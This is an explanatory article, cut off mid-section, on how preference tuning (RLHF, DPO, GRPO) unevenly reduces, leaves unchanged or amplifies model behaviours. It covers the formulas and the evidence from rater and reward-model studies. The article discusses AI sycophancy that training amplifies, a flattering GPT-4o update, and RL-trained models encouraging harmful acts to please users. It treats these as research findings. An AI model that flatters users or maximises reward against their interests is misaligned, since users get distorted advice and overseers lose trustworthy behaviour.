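# Does preference tuning correct all unwanted behaviours equally? Gaps in what human-feedback training covers, and how to detect them

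## Preference tuning and what it means to cover a behaviour

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which response to a prompt is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT in 2022. Developers use preference tuning to make models more helpful, safer and easier to talk to. But a single training run can make one unwanted behaviour rarer, leave another unchanged and make a third more common. The outcome depends heavily on which differences between responses the judgements capture and which prompts the developer collected them for.

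### From base model to assistant

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a prompt, it writes a plausible continuation, which may not be an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full course of later training, gave a two-sentence answer.

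*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The first step was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The model was still trained to predict the next piece of text, but the text was now a request followed by a good reply.

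Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from the SFT model. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so each prompt produced several comparisons. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives a response a score predicting how raters would judge it. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person judged responses in that stage, so the contractors' rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's scores.

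Raters liked the outcome. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

### What one pair teaches

Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset (HH) is a public collection of such comparisons. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) reproduces a pair from it in which the user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. In the chosen response, the assistant says it can't answer because it is unfamiliar with that sort of theft. In the rejected response, it considers foot traffic and security cameras and concludes that night is better.

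A human reader can guess why the rater preferred one response, but the reward model is given only the ranking. Although one response helps with a theft and the other doesn't, they also differ in length, in how confident they sound and in whether they engage with the question at all. The chosen response doesn't object to stealing and only claims ignorance. A single pair doesn't show which of these differences mattered to the rater. Over many thousands of pairs, some features predict the raters' choices better than others, and the reward model's score comes to track those features. The language model is even further removed from the raters' reasons, because it receives only this score for each response and is trained to raise it.

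Raters also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to predict a probability of choosing each response. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, applied to pairs of responses. For two responses A and B to the same prompt it reads:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

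The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. On the right, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Where the prompt matters, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the evasive answer about the store scores 2 and the helpful one scores 0, the formula gives an 88% probability that a rater will choose the evasive answer.

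Reward model training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order affect training most. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a feature that both responses share does not affect the loss if it adds the same amount to each score.

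The reinforcement-learning stage then looks for the language model that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the model itself writes, so the first term is the model's average reward. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that preference tuning starts from, normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the model in training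 writes. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty lowers the reward by $\beta \times 2.3$ points. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to change in ways that raise the reward.

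*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, with people picking the best of four responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty a language model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also tends to preserve any behaviour that the reward does not discourage, wanted or not.

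Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective but does not need a separate reward model. It uses $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Training on a pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the score ranks the rejected response higher. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model does not generate and test new responses during training.

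### Why "RLHF" and "post-training" are different treatments

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have added other signals. A language model now often does the judging. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria. In the method described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model judges each criterion and the results are combined into a single reward, which can be only as accurate as the model's judgments. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests.

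Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and saved models for every stage of its training. Its Instruct version and InstructGPT both went through imitation, comparison and reinforcement learning, but their training was otherwise mostly different.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
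| SFT data | About 13,000 prompts, answers by contractors | About 2.15 million prompts, many answers by other models |
| Source of comparisons | Contractors' rankings | A strong model's answer set against a weak model's; a GPT model as judge |
| Training on comparisons | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | The reward model's score | Maths checker, code tests, instruction checks, language-model judge for chat |
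| Divergence penalty in reinforcement learning | Yes | No |

In some of the Olmo 3 pairs, one answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a model with 0.6 billion, and the pipeline labels the larger model's answer as better without evaluating either response. Such a pair carries information about flattery, for example, only if the two models differ in how much they flatter.

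A finding about "RLHF" from 2022 concerns human rankings, a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A finding about "post-training" from 2025 or 2026 may concern a training run that used almost none of these. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Authors also use "RLHF" inconsistently. Li and colleagues apply it to DPO as well as PPO, and their main figures compare the finished model with the base model, so they include the effects of SFT. *Preference tuning* is a safer name for what RLHF and DPO have in common. It covers training on judgements of which response is better, whoever or whatever makes them, but not training against a maths checker.

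### Reduced, unchanged, amplified

Asking whether training corrects a behaviour requires a standard to judge it by. A *behavioural deviation* is a repeatable departure from a stated standard, which might be the developer's intention, factual accuracy or what people do on the same task. For example, when GPT-3 summarised a passage or answered questions about it, 41% of its outputs contained information that was not in the passage. The standard here is fidelity to the source, and the departure happens too often to be chance. With InstructGPT, the figure fell to 21%.

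Training can reduce a deviation, leave it unchanged or amplify it, and Li and colleagues found all three effects in one set of experiments. They trained four base models of up to 7 billion parameters with SFT on the HH data, then with either PPO or DPO. The rate at which the models failed to recognise wrongful acts as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Toxic output hardly changed. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%. These are small, old models, and the percentages won't carry over to current ones. InstructGPT's results were less extreme but also uneven. Its toxic output fell by about a quarter when it was prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias.

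Li and colleagues tested *matched checkpoints*, which are versions of one model saved from successive training stages and compared on the same test. The comparison showed that SFT produced most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes. Without the intermediate version, the rise would have seemed to come from preference tuning.

*Persistence* means that a behaviour's measured rate is similar before and after training, as with toxicity here, whatever the cause. One possible cause is a *measurement artefact*, a result that comes from a test's format, wording or scoring rather than from a tendency the model shows outside the test.

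The bias and ethics scores above show how artefacts can arise. Li and colleagues measured bias by asking models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, so answering "yes" made a model look more biased. They measured ethics by asking whether a wrongful act was against human morality, so "yes" was the correct answer. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical, and the scores did move in those directions. Li and colleagues suspect that the bias result comes from a growing inclination to agree with users. That would be a real deviation, but a different one from prejudice, and it might also explain some of the apparent improvement in ethics. A *forced-choice test*, which makes the model pick from fixed options with no room for a qualified answer, can produce similar artefacts. The truthfulness test in the same study was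 of this type, with four or five options per question. Comparing matched checkpoints doesn't solve this problem, because a badly designed test can mislead at every stage.

### Coverage and its gaps

A *targeted behaviour* is one that the training data or reward was designed to change. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the chosen responses in their preference pairs tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and that training on such pairs made models wordy. They filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs to keep the length difference within 100 tokens (word pieces), which made verbosity a targeted behaviour. The unfiltered pairs had also affected verbosity, but unintentionally.

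*Coverage* is the degree to which the training signal separates responses that show a behaviour from those that do not, in the settings where the behaviour occurs. Li and colleagues ran a toxicity detector over their training pairs and found that 8.6% of the rejected responses were highly toxic, against 5.7% of the chosen ones. The comparisons therefore only slightly favour less toxic responses, and SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, including the toxic ones. Li and colleagues give this as the reason toxicity rose slightly after SFT, then fell to roughly its original level after PPO or DPO. This is plausible, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

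Preference data can fail to cover a behaviour because no pair of responses differs in it. Suppose that in every pair that mentions a nurse, both responses call the nurse "she". Raters may have firm views about the pronoun, but they can't express them by choosing between the responses, and the shared pronoun drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. Collecting more prompts about nurses won't help unless some of the pairs differ in the pronoun.

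Coverage can also fail because no prompt represents the setting, even if the comparisons address the behaviour well in other settings. Olmo 3 Instruct can call tools such as a search engine. Its SFT data included 227,579 tool-use prompts, but the published lists show no such category for DPO or reinforcement learning. The DPO data contained more than 26,000 safety prompts. The model can therefore learn a good deal from the comparisons about refusing a dangerous request in conversation, but much less about refusing the same request when it could carry it out with a tool. The remedy for this gap is to add new prompts that involve tool use.

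The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model's scores partly fit this picture. Its score on a standard function-calling test went from 48.9 after SFT to 49.6 after DPO and 49.8 at the end, while its score on a mathematics test rose from 65.1 to 79.6 to 87.3. But a flat score can have other causes, and the same model's score on factual questions that it answered with a search tool rose from 74.2 to 79.8 during DPO. Some of what a model learns evidently carries over to settings that the comparisons left out. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, but it still sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

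## How the reward decides which behaviours change

The RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward and any reference model. We can use it to calculate how often each behaviour would occur after ideal training, including behaviours that no rater thought about. Real training only approximates this solution, but it still explains much of why training corrects some behaviours more than others.

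### The optimum of the objective

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ to enforce the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

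$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, this rearranges to $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$. Taking exponentials, and putting the prompt back, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

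where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So ideal training multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. Solving it for $r$ gives the DPO score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$. This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two of them. For the same reason, adding a fixed amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimum.

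### Equal rewards leave the odds alone

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds don't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't help the less likely response. Both probabilities can rise if other responses become less likely, but their ratio stays the same. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one of two equally correct answers was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training.

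When rewards differ, the reference model's odds still affect the result. Suppose that model flatters 99 times for every frank answer it gives. For frank answers to become as common as flattering ones, their reward must be higher by $\beta \log 99$, which is 2.3 points at $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller reward advantage makes frank answers more common but leaves them in the minority. When $\beta$ is very small, almost any advantage is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, an advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

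### An example with rudeness and a verbal tic

Suppose 40% of a reference model's answers are rude, and 30% contain a verbal tic (a needless "to be honest"). Rude answers get a reward of −1 and all others get 0. The tic doesn't affect the reward. Let $\beta$ be 0.5.

The formula first multiplies the probability of each rude answer by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, and leaves the probabilities of polite answers unchanged. The total is then $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.135 = 0.654$, so after rescaling, the probability of a rude answer falls from 40% to $0.054/0.654$, or about 8%.

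What happens to the tic depends on which answers it occurs in. If it is independent of rudeness, then 30% of polite answers and 30% of rude ones contain it, and its overall rate stays at 30%. But suppose it occurs in 40% of polite answers and 15% of rude ones. The overall rate before training is still 30%, and training now has this effect:

| Kind of answer | Share before | Factor before rescaling | Share after |
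|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, with the tic | 24% | 1 | 36.7% |
| Polite, without it | 36% | 1 | 55.0% |
| Rude, with the tic | 6% | 0.135 | 1.2% |
| Rude, without it | 34% | 0.135 | 7.0% |

The tic has gone from 30% to about 38%, though nobody rewarded it, because there are now more polite answers. Polite answers contain it exactly as often as before. With a smaller $\beta$, the overall rate would rise towards 40%, the rate among polite answers, but would not exceed it. If the tic had instead appeared in 45% of rude answers and 20% of polite ones, it would have dropped to about 22%. Raters were indifferent to the tic in both cases, but someone who tracked only the tic might conclude that they liked it in the first and disliked it in the second.

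### Covariance with reward

The example is a case of a general result. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the behaviour's rate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

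The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when the behaviour is more common among responses with large weights $e^{r/\beta}$. When $1/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $p$ is the behaviour's rate in the reference model, $\bar r_1$ the average reward of responses that show it and $\bar r_0$ the average reward of those that don't. In the table above, answers with the tic average −0.2 and answers without it about −0.49, which makes the covariance 0.06.

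The approximation predicts the direction of a change well, but it predicts the size poorly when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.5$ it puts the tic at 42% instead of 38%, and rudeness at an impossible −8%. As $1/\beta$ grows, a behaviour's rate changes at a speed exactly equal to its covariance with reward among the current model's responses. As rude answers become scarce, there is less rudeness for the tic to correlate with, and its covariance with reward falls from 0.06 to about 0.02 by $\beta = 0.5$.

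The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all responses and about 0.01 for one that appears in 99% of them. Training therefore changes a nearly universal habit slowly at first, even if raters dislike it, because there are few responses without it to favour.

A behaviour's average reward can also be a misleading guide to whether training makes it more common. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers score −1 and one in ten scores +3, while every frank answer scores 0. Flattery then averages −0.6, and at $\beta = 10$ it becomes slightly rarer. At $\beta = 0.5$ its odds rise about fortyfold, because the few high-scoring answers outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, so a reward model that scores frank answers higher on average can still produce a more flattering language model.

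Everything so far applies to each prompt separately, but a behaviour's overall rate is an average over prompts. If the behaviour becomes more common on some prompts and less common on others, the overall rate may hardly change.

A behaviour has good coverage when its covariance with reward is large and has the right sign on the prompts where it occurs. Li and colleagues found only a slight difference in toxicity between chosen and rejected responses, which means the covariance was small. A large covariance doesn't show that raters cared about the behaviour, though, since it may have occurred alongside something else they preferred, as the tic did.

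Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They had models write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for some prompts, and correction scored higher for others. They then sampled $N$ responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-$N$, applies more optimization pressure as $N$ grows. With larger $N$, agreement became more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second. This supports the prediction, but best-of-$N$ selects among a fixed model's responses and does not train it. The only comparison that involved training was between an SFT model and its PPO version, and the PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often.

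By the same mathematics, the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from increasing is a penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ on each response that shows it, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without the behaviour. For the tic, a penalty of 0.18 points keeps the rate at 30%, and rudeness ends at 8.9% instead of 8.3%. The difference in rudeness is small, but the penalty requires a reliable detector for the behaviour, so somebody must already have noticed it.

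All of this concerns how often a model produces a response, not what happens inside it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B kept an internal partisan structure after training had made its political answers balanced.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula treats the probability of every response to every prompt as a separate number. A language model computes all of them from the same parameters, so an update aimed at one response changes others. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, illustrate this with three equally likely responses, where the one in the middle in quality shares half its features with each of the other two. Suppose the data compare only the middle response with the worst, and raters prefer the middle one. Training raises the weight on the features that distinguish the two. The best response has more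 of those features than either, so it gains probability even though no pair contains it. If the update makes the middle response $e$ times as likely as the worst, the best response rises from 33% to about 67%, the worst falls to 9%, and the middle one falls to 24% even though raters preferred it.

A behaviour that raters do not judge can therefore still improve or worsen when it shares features with one they do judge. Experiments are needed to measure how far such changes spread in practice.

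A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case, as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model among the models that training can reach. The trained model will then probably concentrate on a few high-scoring responses and drop others that were just as good. This prediction is qualitative, but it means that equal reward protects a behaviour less than the formula implies.

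Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and the route there does not preserve the odds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on expected reward, with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

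where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one pulls ahead. Treat the four rows of the table as single outcomes, and polite answers without the tic (36%) begin to gain on polite answers with it (24%), though both score 0. The divergence penalty doesn't prevent this at first, because its gradient is zero while the model still equals the reference model. It acts only once the model has moved, and restores the original odds only if training continues for long enough.

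Without a divergence penalty, nothing restores them. Sinha and colleagues trained a model without one on a grid with four equally good regions, and the model put most of its probability on one region. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. A grid is much simpler than a chatbot, but the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct also had no divergence penalty, so the formula can't predict which of several equally rewarded habits would survive that stage.

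### Reinforcement learning needs a sample to work on

Suppose a reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and the answer scores ten points more than any other. At $\beta = 0.5$ the formula multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the optimal model gives it more than 99% of the time. But a training run that samples 3,000 responses has only a 0.3% chance of producing it, and reinforcement learning can't reward a response that is never sampled.

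In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined whether this limit prevents harmful behaviour. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 600 prompts with five responses each. The reward was another language model's estimate of how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half the users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as drinking to cope with work, and the other half were open to cautious advice or balanced answers. The researchers measured how much more the trained model encouraged or agreed with the first group than the second.

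In a setting where the model played a therapist, this gap was smaller in larger chat models (rank correlation −0.84). To separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters in the same way. Both developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size developed little or no gap. They conclude that safety training had made harmful responses so unlikely that reinforcement learning seldom had any to reinforce. Safe responses could also earn high rewards, so the models could improve their scores without producing harmful ones.

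The result is suggestive, but it rests on two base models, and chat models differ from base models in more than their safety training. In the other two settings, general advice and political questions, larger chat models developed larger gaps (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72), so any protection from earlier training depended on the setting.

The models' first answers were also a poor guide to their later behaviour. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap until halfway through training, but its gap then grew larger than those of the two smallest models in its family. Limited sampling could explain this. A response that occurs once in 200 attempts will probably be missing from a check of 100 samples, but it should appear about 15 times in 3,000, and training can reinforce it each time.

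Eshuijs and colleagues add that training on responses from other sources bypasses this protection. They base this claim on earlier work and didn't run the comparison themselves. The mechanism is plausible and applies to wanted behaviour too. If a model almost never gives frank criticism, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, but SFT or DPO can use frank answers that a person or another model wrote.

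### What theorists mean by coverage

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets also use "coverage" to describe whether the data contain the responses a good model would give. In Song and colleagues' definition, a data distribution $\mu$ covers a model $\pi$ if the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. If a good model would give an answer 50% of the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, $C$ must be at least 50, and if the data never contain that answer, no constant is large enough.

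Song and colleagues prove that, when the reference model generates the data, DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF, which samples new responses during training. DPO needs the data to cover every possible model, because its loss involves only the responses in the pairs. Suppose the reference model gives two responses, each 50% of the time, and never a third, while the best model would give the first two 60% and 40% of the time. A model that gives them 57% and 38% of the time has the same DPO loss, because the ratio between them is the same, but the other 5% of the time it gives a response that nobody has judged. Online RLHF would sample that response during training and apply the penalty for differing from the reference model. With bounded rewards, it therefore needs the data to cover only models fairly close to the reference model.

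Song and colleagues added a divergence penalty, computed on the model's own samples, to DPO and tested it on summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose from 44% to 50%.

Coverage in this sense can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new comparisons of the current model's responses in each round. Each update brings the model closer to the best one, so its next batch of responses is more informative. If all pairs come from the initial model, halving the permitted error takes four times as many comparisons in the worst case. With fresh pairs, each halving takes roughly the same number of additional comparisons. The proofs assume a simplified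 model and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Neither result guarantees that training corrects a particular behaviour. In this theory the best model maximises the raters' reward, so a habit that raters ignore doesn't count as an error. A dataset might contain thousands of answers with the verbal tic and thousands without it, which is excellent coverage in the theorists' sense. But if raters choose without regard to the tic, the reward signal still doesn't cover it, and new samples from the model won't change that unless raters or a reward model start taking the tic into account.

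## What raters and reward models notice, miss and reward by mistake

Raters can correct a behaviour only if the two responses in a pair differ in that behaviour, the rater notices the difference, and enough raters share the same preference. The reward model then has to link their choices to that behaviour and not to something that often accompanies it. A mistake at this step can also introduce behaviours that no rater wanted.

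### Pairs that do not differ

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label each response in the HH dataset as helpful or not and as harmless or not. In 73% of the 160,800 response pairs, the labels gave no reason to prefer either response. Two answers labelled helpful can still differ in how helpful they are, but the researchers also read pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the responses apart.

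The same problem affects *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira and colleagues show that, when a user states something false, only comparisons between a response that agrees and one that corrects the mistake can separate the average rewards of the two kinds of response. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the difference between those averages equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response in these comparisons.

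This average can differ in sign from the majority preference, because a few pairs on which raters nearly all agree can outweigh many with a mild preference. Say raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so correction gets the slightly higher average reward.

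### Differences that a rater cannot see

A rater who shares a user's false belief can't recognise that an answer agreeing with it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because the judge then shares every misconception in the prompt. They didn't test this, but giving the same pairs of responses to independent raters would be a fairly easy way to do so.

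Some consequences appear only after the rating. OpenAI's April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes an overly flattering update partly to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up on one comforting answer can't record how a month of such answers will affect the user.

Other behaviours are visible only across many responses. A single answer that recommends a particular brand of running shoes looks unremarkable. A person would have to read dozens of answers to notice that the model always recommends the same brand, so a rater who compares two responses at a time can't see the pattern.

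### Ratings without a settled preference

Raters may have no firm view of a difference even when they can see it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers change when they are asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings of AI systems have the same problem. They distinguish *non-attitudes*, which are responses with no preference behind them, from *constructed preferences*, which raters form on the spot from whatever stands out.

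Ghafouri and colleagues take their first evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses and sometimes scored the same exchange more than once. One rater gave the same greeting and routine reply 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but those shares apply only to cases selected for being inconsistent. Among all 683 near-identical pairs scored by the same person, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points.

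In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts include a few pairs that make nearly the same request in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 15 points or less in 71%. Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

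Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of keeping only the more consistent raters. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

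Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of the verdicts. The paper's abstract gives 18.6%, which appears to be the sum of the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The abstract also gives a shift of more than 13 points in average ratings from filtering. In the detailed results, however, 13.19 points is the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. Filtering would move the average for all raters by only about half as much.

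The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will look less consistent than one who scores them all 100. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The repeated greeting is better evidence because its content was identical each time.

Random answers weaken the reward signal without changing its direction. Suppose people would prefer a frank answer to a flattering one 90% of the time if they thought about it, but 40% of the ratings are coin flips. The frank answer then wins only 74% of comparisons, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training would multiply the odds of a frank answer by 8 instead of 81. Inconsistent ratings that lean one way, as they seem to in PluriHarms, would also shift the signal.

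Genuine disagreement can have an even larger effect. If half the raters love jokes in an answer and the other half hate them, jokes win half the comparisons and the reward model learns no preference for or against them. Raters may also read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. Each applies their reading consistently, so asking a rater the same question twice won't reveal the problem.

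Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train any reward models, so it remains unknown how much filtering would improve one. They also couldn't predict which raters would be inconsistent from age, politics, education or personality. A developer would have to identify these raters by repeating some items, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate adds about 5% to the cost of collecting ratings.

### What the reward scores respond to

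The next possible point of failure is the reward model. Besides labelling the pairs, Revel and colleagues developed a way to estimate what a reward model rewards. They compared two small public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One had learned from three datasets about web answers, summaries and instructions, and the other from those datasets plus HH. GPT-4 Turbo marked each HH response for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers call the other 17, which include eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's scores:

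$$r = a_i + \sum_k b_k f_k + \varepsilon$$

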